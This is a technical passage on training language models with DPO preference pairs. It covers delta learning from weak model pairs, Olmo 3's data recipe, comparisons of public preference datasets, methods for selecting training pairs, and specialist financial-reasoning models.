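Geng and colleagues first tested this on a feature they could count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. When the team reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. DPO exaggerated a consistent difference between the paired answers far beyond anything in the data, which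 helps if that difference is quality but can do harm if it is a side effect such as length.

They then tested general quality by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but it required no answers better than those the model could already write.

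Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that decides between yes and no with one weighted sum. In this setting a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves an arrow that points partly towards the truth, however poor both teachers are. The student can improve if

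$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the true direction. $N$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%, which correspond to cosines of about 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, unrelated errors would typically give an $N$ of about 0.008, so the second term is only about 0.007 and the student can learn from both teachers. Training has to stop in time, because long training also passes on the teachers' errors. The proof relies on the errors being mostly unrelated, but language models trained on similar text may well share many of them.

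### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The larger test used Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its preference data covers 271,000 prompts. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion weights, wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

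Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better and did not judge individual pairs. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation the original recipe needed.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH (competition problems) | IFEval (following exact instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) |
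|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, the source of chosen answers | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |

The weak pairs led by an average of 0.4 points, which is best treated as a tie. The Qwen models were also weaker than the student only on average. Qwen 3B was twice as accurate as the student on competition mathematics, so some of the student's gain there may have come from learning from a better model. IFEval is stronger evidence that weak pairs can help, because the student improved by seven points even though both Qwen models scored below it.

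Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also performed as well as the original preference data when training started from another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT.

To find out how large the gap needs to be, Geng and colleagues trained on paired answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, and added little after that. SFT results kept improving as the answers got better, but even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model.

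The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers over the 32B model's, and also when it was trained to prefer them over the 14B model's. In both runs, the chosen and rejected answers all became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are far better than the student's, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

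### How Olmo 3 built its pairs

The Allen Institute used the same idea for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and released the models with their training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions, Think, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, in which programs checked many of the answers.

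The 7B Think model's SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, including traces from strong open reasoning models. The team also had traces from Qwen3 32B, one of the few models whose reasoning was openly available, but SFT on them lowered a development model's score on every benchmark and reduced its average from 70.3 to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these answers were worse than those the model had already been trained on.

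The same Qwen3 32B answers became useful when paired with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks and was far stronger than the student, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn from two weak answers. It supports the narrower point that training on comparisons can work when imitating the better answers fails.

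The prompts in the Think data came from the Instruct data and two older preference sets, including UltraFeedback. The team removed unsuitable chosen answers, such as ones in which the model named another company as its developer, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because their errors might add useful contrast. Because long traces take a lot of compute to generate, the team first compared mixtures of prompts using short answers, then produced traces only for the best three mixtures. They trained the 7B model on 150,000 pairs and the 32B model on 200,000, each for one epoch.

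Olmo 3's version of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens and sets β to 5. This value isn't comparable to the β of 0.1 in the original DPO experiments, because after the division by length, the total log-ratio of a 1,000-token answer is multiplied by only 0.005.

The Instruct model used about 260,000 pairs, some of which GPT-4.1 had judged. The team first tried to improve an older dataset by using a better judge and newer models to write the answers. A development model averaged 55.4 after DPO on the new pairs, compared with 55.5 on the old ones, probably because nearly all the new answers were good and so the answers in each pair differed little in quality. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer, which Tunstall and colleagues had deliberately avoided for Zephyr, raised it to 57.4. Pairing answers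 from a large and a small model, and preferring the large model's without using a judge, gave 57.6. Combining these pairs with the judged ones gave 60.4.

Larger models also write longer answers. In a fifth of the size-based pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. To stop the Instruct model from learning to write overly long answers, the team kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers made better use of the length limit.

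### What DPO added between SFT and reinforcement learning

DPO improved the 32B Think model's reasoning and programming but made it slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning then corrected this decline.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer run (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
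| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning alone could have produced the same gains. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B model with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, but the order fits the team's other results. The DPO model also solved more competition problems when allowed 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than raise the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce.

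DPO used far less compute than the other two stages. For the 32B model, a complete search for the best learning rate took about 18 hours, with 64 Nvidia H100 processors per run. That is at most 1,152 processor-hours per run, or about $2,300 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The SFT search used four runs of 36 hours on 256 processors each, or about 37,000 processor-hours. The first reinforcement-learning stage took about five days on 224 processors, or 27,000 processor-hours, and the longer run added another 113,000. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate 400,000 answers, and an unstable cluster stretched the stage over several days. The 7B models used fewer processors, 32 for Think and 16 for Instruct.

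The new Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct model, described in the 2026 update of the Olmo 3 report, went through the same three stages, including DPO. Among other open reasoning models from 2025, SmolLM3 was trained with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker3 was trained with only SFT. There is no reliable count of models that use DPO, partly because most leading developers don't disclose their preference data.

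### Does the chosen answer matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters little. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so a different starting model can't explain the disagreement.

Their theory derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an answer among the chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ its probability among the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, the best policy satisfies

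$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this policy reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues therefore think it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen answers. They add that changing the rejected answers makes little difference if the change affects only answers that are rare among the chosen ones.

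But the formula contains only the ratio of the two distributions, so it also permits delta learning. In this invented example, β is 1 and the chosen answers are worse than what the reference model writes:

| Quality of answer | Reference model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Ratio, chosen to rejected | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 10% | 2% | 5 | 50% |
| Fair | 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 45% |
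| Poor | 20% | 30% | 58% | 0.52 | 5% |

SFT on the chosen answers would reduce the share of excellent answers from 20% towards 10%. The best policy under DPO raises it to 50%, because excellent answers are five times as common among the chosen as among the rejected.

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected answers come from the current policy. For a small β, they show it is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy has almost no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so only the push towards the chosen answers remains. In their UltraFeedback experiment, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than a point on four other benchmarks.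 SPIN is similar, since its rejected answers come from the model's previous version.

The main experiments used five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked each set of answers as best, high, medium, low and worst.

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
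| High over worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Higher-quality chosen answers clearly helped, but in the rows where the worst answer was the rejected one, they also widened the gap, so the team tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

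The two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain size, and the pairs in these tests may already have been past that point. The groups measured quality on different scales, so nobody can check this directly. Training on even the lowest-quality pairs, which preferred a low-quality answer to the worst one, doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score.

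The choice of benchmark also matters. In both studies, AlpacaEval 2 scores depend heavily on the quality of the chosen answers. In the Tülu 3 experiment, replacing the chosen answers from Qwen 3B with ones from Qwen 1.5B lowered the score from 36.1 to 15.8. A wider gap can also improve other skills without raising the AlpacaEval 2 score. When Ettinger and colleagues made the rejected answers worse, their model's average score rose by two points and its programming and science scores improved, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 47.5 to 47.0.

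Researchers still disagree about how much a student model gains from chosen answers that are better than its own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit on average across a broad set of tests, while Pan and colleagues found a large one in chat. For a developer, the first step is to make sure the pairs differ clearly in quality. Paying for better chosen answers makes most sense after that, and mainly if users will judge the model in conversation.

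### Five public datasets compared

Developers who download preference pairs instead of making them have little information about their quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on each of five public datasets, using the same settings, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO contains the Tülu 3 pairs. The ORPO dataset is a mixture of about 40,000 pairs that shares its name with the training method. The table gives averages for two of the models and, for the Llama model, results on a programming test (HumanEval) and a science test (ARC).

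| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 |

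TuluDPO was the best of the five datasets for all eight models, although it is much larger than most of the others. A specialised dataset can make a model worse in other areas. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the Llama model its best programming score but lowered its science score by ten points. The Qwen model gained as much in programming and its science score did not fall, so the damage depends on the starting model.

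An independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in each of the four general datasets. Not every disagreement is a labelling error, since reward models often disagree with people too. In HelpSteer, the two answers in a pair usually received similar scores, which may help explain why training on it improved neither model much.

Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from all five datasets by keeping pairs with clear prompts and labels that matched the reward model's scores. Their first version, with 170,000 pairs, did worse than TuluDPO at programming and following instructions because the filter had removed too many useful examples of some tasks. Adding back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 others fixed this. The final version has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO and gave all eight models a higher average score.

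### Behaviour the model does not already show

All these experiments strengthened abilities that the model already had to some degree. In an online comment, Oliver Daniels, a PhD student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a different, informal test of whether DPO could make a model talk like a pirate without being told to. He instructed a model to talk like a pirate and used its answers as the chosen ones, with normal answers as the rejected ones. After DPO, Qwen3-30B generally did not talk like a pirate without the instruction, which matched an earlier result that he was trying to replicate.

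In a second version, he added the sentence "Play the role of a fictional character in your response" to every prompt, in both training and testing. The larger Qwen3-235B then talked like a pirate on about 60% of prompts it had not seen in training.

Daniels suggests that DPO can teach a behaviour only if two conditions hold. The model has to represent the difference between the paired answers as that behaviour, which he expects larger models to do better. The behaviour also has to be close enough to what the model already does that widening the gap on the training pairs makes it appear elsewhere, as when asking for a fictional character brings pirate talk closer.

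The second condition matters because the DPO loss measures only changes relative to the reference model. Suppose a pirate answer starts with a log-probability of −300, and training raises it to −250 while the normal answer's stays the same. At β = 0.1 the margin is 5 and the loss is below 0.01, so training on that pair has almost finished. The pirate answer is now $e^{50}$ times as likely as before, but the model is still extremely unlikely to write it.

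This is weak evidence, because Daniels changed the model and the prompt together and doesn't report how often the larger model talked like a pirate before training. But it fits the other results. Llama already used bold headings before DPO made them much more frequent, whereas Tunstall and colleagues' pre-trained model did not learn the format of a conversation from DPO alone. If a specialist model has to write in a form that its base model almost never produces, such as a particular kind of legal opinion, SFT on demonstrations should come before DPO.

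## UltraFeedback subsets: how many preference pairs are enough

A few thousand preference pairs can produce most of DPO's effect on chat benchmarks, though the Olmo 3 team trained on 150,000 to 260,000. Much of the evidence comes from UltraFeedback. Its usual version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

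A claim that a method needs less data can refer to any of three numbers: the pairs available for training, the pairs used after selection, or the labels that people or models had to produce. A method that trains on 6,000 pairs out of 60,000 may still need 60,000 labels to make the selection.

### How far a random subset goes

Selecting preference pairs is only worthwhile if the selected subset beats a random one of the same size, and random subsets do well. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT with all of UltraFeedback and with a random tenth, about 6,100 pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 2.6% before DPO to 17.5% with the random tenth and 18.4% with the full set, so a tenth of the pairs gave 94% of the gain. The same starting model scored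 12.2 in Geng and colleagues' tests, so these figures are only comparable with one another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs with a similar mix of score gaps. They ran DPO on each set and on both together, then compared each model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with those of its SFT version. In this range, more pairs brought no consistent benefit. Llama 3.1 8B won 73% of comparisons after training on 12,227 pairs, 78% after 48,908 and 73% after all 61,135. Qwen3 8B won 68%, 64% and 64%, respectively.

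Skills other than chat may need more data. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the Skywork dataset, which has 77,000 pairs. The model trained on the full set picked the better answer in 83.5% of reasoning tests, compared with 63.4% for the one trained on a random tenth. The first version of UltraMix had a similar weakness in programming.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts teach a model little, whichever answers a judge compares. If a user asks whether the model is an AI, all its answers will be much the same. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use a measure called preference variance to find prompts whose answers differ more. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ that the policy writes to the same prompt,

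$$\text{PVar}(x)=\text{Var}(p)\qquad\text{with}\quad p=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Its average is always one half, because either answer could have come first. The variance is 0 if the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer in every comparison, and it approaches its maximum of 0.25 as all the comparisons become certain. To estimate the variance, Guo and colleagues had the model write five answers per prompt, scored them with a separate reward model, and averaged $(p-0.5)^2$ over all the pairs.

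Suppose the five answers to one prompt have rewards of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Four of the ten pairs have a gap of 4, which makes $p$ 0.98, and the other six are ties, so the variance is 0.09. With rewards of 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, six pairs have a gap of 4 and the variance is 0.14. A simpler rule that uses only the gap between the best and worst answers would rank the two prompts equally, and one badly misjudged answer could distort its ranking. On two other datasets, with reward models of three sizes, choosing by variance beat the simpler rule in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

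The theoretical argument is that low variance limits the size of a DPO update:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert\le C\times\text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on β, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the model's output is to its weights. The proof divides pairs by whether $p$ lies within a distance $c$ of one half. For pairs inside that range, DPO's weight is nearly constant, so the pushes on different answers almost cancel and leave at most an amount proportional to $c$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, shows that at most a fraction $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of pairs lie outside. The total is therefore at most proportional to $c+\text{PVar}/c^2$, and minimising this over $c$ gives a bound proportional to the cube root of $\text{PVar}$.

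This bound is a weak guide to choosing data. It guarantees that low-variance prompts produce small updates, but not that high-variance prompts produce large or useful ones. The cube root also makes the bound loose, since a prompt with a thousandth of the maximum variance still has a tenth of the maximum limit.

A more basic problem is that the theorem uses the policy's implicit rewards and averages over pairs without using a judge's labels. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the theorem implies no update, whereas real DPO learns from its first step. A second theorem includes the separate reward model but adds error terms. If that model and the policy's implicit reward differ by 0.125 on a single answer, the error alone equals the maximum possible variance.

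The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on half of the prompts in each dataset. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring of the five answers, according to the reward model, as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest-variance half | Random half | Lowest-variance half |
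|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The margins over random choice range from 0.2 to 3.4 points. Each score has a standard error of one to two points, so most of these margins could individually be due to chance, though the order is the same in every row. On UltraFeedback, even the lowest-variance half scored within a point of the random half.

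The best-known result uses UltraFeedback's existing labels, which Guo and colleagues describe as human although GPT-4 produced them. Llama scored 34.3 after DPO on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance, about 6,000 pairs, and 32.5 after DPO on the full set. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the scores were 30.3 and 28.8. These leads are about as large as the standard errors. A random 10% of prompts nearly matched the full set in Qi and colleagues' test, but this comparison doesn't include one, so it doesn't show how much the choice of prompts contributed.

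### Choosing pairs by the implicit reward gap

Qi and colleagues select from pairs that are already labelled. They use a DPO-trained model and its earlier SFT version to calculate the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between the two rewards.

The reason for choosing pairs with small gaps is that they get more weight in the DPO update. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a gap of 5 has a weight of 0.007. But these weights are for the model used to select the pairs. A new model starts with equal weights for all pairs, so the argument works only if the same pairs are hard for both models. The method also counts negative gaps as the smallest, so it first picks pairs that the selecting model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Some of these will be hard cases and others labelling errors.

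The target model was again Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Pairs available | Smallest-gap tenth | Random tenth | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The method consistently beat random choice, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points before the length correction.

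Qi and colleagues recommend keeping 10–15% of a dataset, based on reward models trained on parts of SHP. These models were 63% accurate when trained on 5% of the pairs, 71% on 10% and 70% on all of them. That percentage is unlikely to apply to other datasets. The 5% subset of SHP had about 19,000 pairs, while a reward model trained on 6,100 selected UltraFeedback pairs was 73% accurate.

### A pair can help one model and harm another

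Qi and colleagues found that three different selecting models led to reward models of similar accuracy, and concluded that a pair's difficulty is much the same for every model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair's value depends on the model in training. They start from a pair's influence, an estimate of how far training on it would improve results on a set of validation pairs:

$$\text{influence}(d)\approx g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_d$$

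Here $g_d$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $d$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient over the validation pairs. If the two point the same way, an update that lowers the loss on $d$ also lowers it on the validation pairs.

Zhang and colleagues calculated influence for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, then continued training separately on the low-, middle- and high-influence thirds. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. Training on the low-influence third made the models worse at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers in new pairs. Training on the high-influence third first lowered the loss on new pairs and then raised it, because the models widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers on a few pairs while narrowing it on many others.

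Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs takes about ten hours on the 1B model, which makes it too slow for large models. Zhang and colleagues replace it with two quicker measures that together take five minutes. One is the pair's implicit reward gap under the model being trained. The other is the difference between that model's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation pairs. They keep pairs in the middle range of both measures, which excludes the pairs with the smallest gaps that Qi and colleagues prefer.

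In the main experiments the method kept 52–64% of the 48,908 training pairs, or about 25,000 to 31,000. The table shows the share of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won against its SFT version, as judged by other language models.

| Model | Share of pairs kept | Selected pairs | Random subset of equal size | All training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 87.1 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 71.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
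| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 76.0 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 76.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 85.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |

This method beats random choice by 7 to 12 points, a far larger margin than the other two methods achieve. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the method has four adjustable cut-offs and random choice has none. It also uses 12,227 extra labelled pairs for validation. These seem to matter for Llama, which won 84% of comparisons when the team used only the validation-based measure and 77% when they used only the reward gap. But the full method still reached 80%, slightly above training on all the pairs, when the team deliberately reversed 40% of the validation labels.

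The subsets the method chose overlapped more for models from the same family than for those from different families, which supports the claim that a preference pair's value depends on the model. This finding is consistent with Qi and colleagues' result, since different subsets can work equally well.

The gain also depends on the training algorithm. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), training on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.04 to 0.18 across preference-training algorithms.

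### Active selection in online DPO

The methods above choose prompts or pairs before training starts. In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch at every training step, a judge compares some pairs of them, and the program makes an ordinary DPO update. Unlike in iterative DPO, the reference model stays fixed. The pairs always reflect the model's current output, but a judge has to be available for the whole run.

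Active selection tries to send the judge only the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection, with the same number of labels for each. The active method first keeps the prompts where the model is least certain what to write. It then takes the pairs with the widest implicit reward gap from these prompts, the opposite of Qi and colleagues' rule.

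The experiments tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights on harmlessness, helpfulness and UltraFeedback prompts, using 10,000 examples for each. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, although not every model was tested with every judge. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate against the SFT model in 17 of the 27 combinations. With GPT-5 as the judge on UltraFeedback prompts, Qwen2.5-7B beat the SFT model in 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection gave no improvement over SFT. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection led for all four models, by 3 to 19 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

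Most of the active method's clear wins came in settings where some random runs had collapsed. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model called Beaver, lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random selection and none with active selection. The spread across seeds is consistent with one very bad run out of three. In one collapse under Beaver, the model ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts while its win rate stayed above 70%. But active selection did not reliably prevent large losses. With a weaker reward model on UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

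Each cycle of selecting and training also took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on small models, and did not cover programming or long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' larger gains came from filtering a fixed dataset, so these results don't refute them. A single seed could have favoured either active or random selection in Oh and colleagues' tests, which shows why a selection method needs repeated runs and a random baseline.

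### When selection saves labels

A selection method can save labels only if it chooses before anyone has judged the answers. The table applies the three counts to UltraFeedback.

| Method | Pairs available | Pairs trained on | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest preference variance (Guo and colleagues) | about 60,000 | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Smallest implicit reward gap (Qi and colleagues) | 61,000 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
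| Middle range for the model in training (Zhang and colleagues) | 61,135 | 25,000–31,000 | 61,135 |

Preference variance can save labels because it is calculated before labelling, using only prompts, the model's own answers and a reward model. A developer who selected prompts this way would pay for only the 6,000 labels in the table, although in the experiment all the labels already existed. The model first has to write 300,000 answers, five for each prompt, and the reward model has to score them. This is worthwhile if experts do the labelling, but the reward model must be able to tell good answers from bad in their field. If it is accurate enough, it could also label the pairs, as in Guo and colleagues' tests on half the prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also works before labelling, using active learning to choose which answers to each prompt a judge should compare.

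Selecting pairs by implicit reward gap saves only training time, not labelling, because the gap can't be calculated until each pair has a chosen answer. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full set. The 83 minutes exclude the time taken to obtain the DPO-trained model that does the selecting, which is negligible if a suitable one is free to download.

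Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed or, in their set-up, the amount of training. The model makes one pass over all 48,908 training pairs to calculate the measures, then two passes over the selected pairs. When 64% are selected, it processes about 111,500 pairs in total, compared with 97,800 for two passes over the full set. Training a copy of the model on validation pairs adds to that total. The extra work is worthwhile only if the better results hold up.

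A developer who must pay for every label can start with a random sample, train on it, and test the model on separate examples from the field. If adding a second sample of the same size doesn't clearly improve the model, choosing more carefully among similar pairs is unlikely to help much either, and the money is better spent on prompts that cover skills the first sample missed.

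## Two specialist models trained with DPO: financial reasoning and web research

Most research on preference pairs uses general chat models. A developer of a specialist model usually has less data, but can often check whether an answer is right. Pairs can then be made easily by having a model attempt the same question several times and a judge pick out good and bad attempts. Two projects applied DPO to such pairs after SFT, one to train a model that answers questions about company accounts and the other to train OffSeeker, an agent that researches questions on the web.

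### Financial reasoning

*Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models*, a 2025 study by Cai, Liu and colleagues from Amazon Web Services, uses FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company reports. One question gives an airline's fuel costs as $9,896 million, or 23.6% of operating expenses, and asks for the total operating expenses. The training set has 6,251 questions with reference answers.

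DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, answered every question ten times with a reasoning trace, as did a model with 1.5 billion weights built to imitate it. R1 also summarised its own traces. This produced 187,506 traces. A language model then compared the final answers with the reference answers, ignoring differences in format and rounding. About 75% of R1's answers were correct, compared with 38% of the smaller model's.

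The team used these traces to train Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights that could already write out its reasoning. Every run used LoRA and lasted three epochs.

| SFT data | Examples | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.1% |
| Reference answers without reasoning | 6,251 | 72.7% |
| Smaller model's correct traces | 23,678 | 60.2% |
| R1's correct traces | 46,647 | 75.0% |
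| Shorter half of R1's correct traces | 23,300 | 73.3% |
| Summaries of R1's correct traces | 46,647 | 72.6% |

The quality of the reasoning mattered even when the final answer was right. Training on the smaller model's traces lowered accuracy by 11 points, although the team kept only those with correct answers, while training on R1's traces raised it by four points. The model trained on R1's traces did better than R1, which scored 71.8%, perhaps because the filter had removed R1's mistakes.

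DPO training then started from the best SFT model. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the datasets differed in where the answers came from.

| DPO pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers from R1 or both from the smaller model | 96,191 | 75.1% |
| The same, for the hardest quarter of questions | 15,088 | 75.5% |
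| R1's correct answer over the smaller model's wrong one | 23,929 | 69.7% |
| Both answers from the SFT model itself | 19,450 | 78.6% |

FinQA's test set has 1,147 questions, so training on the pairs in the top two rows gave only one and six more correct answers than SFT alone, which could easily be chance. Training on pairs made from the model's own attempts gave 42 more. To make those pairs, the SFT model answered each training question 20 times, about 125,000 answers in all. Its wrong answers contain the mistakes it tends to make.

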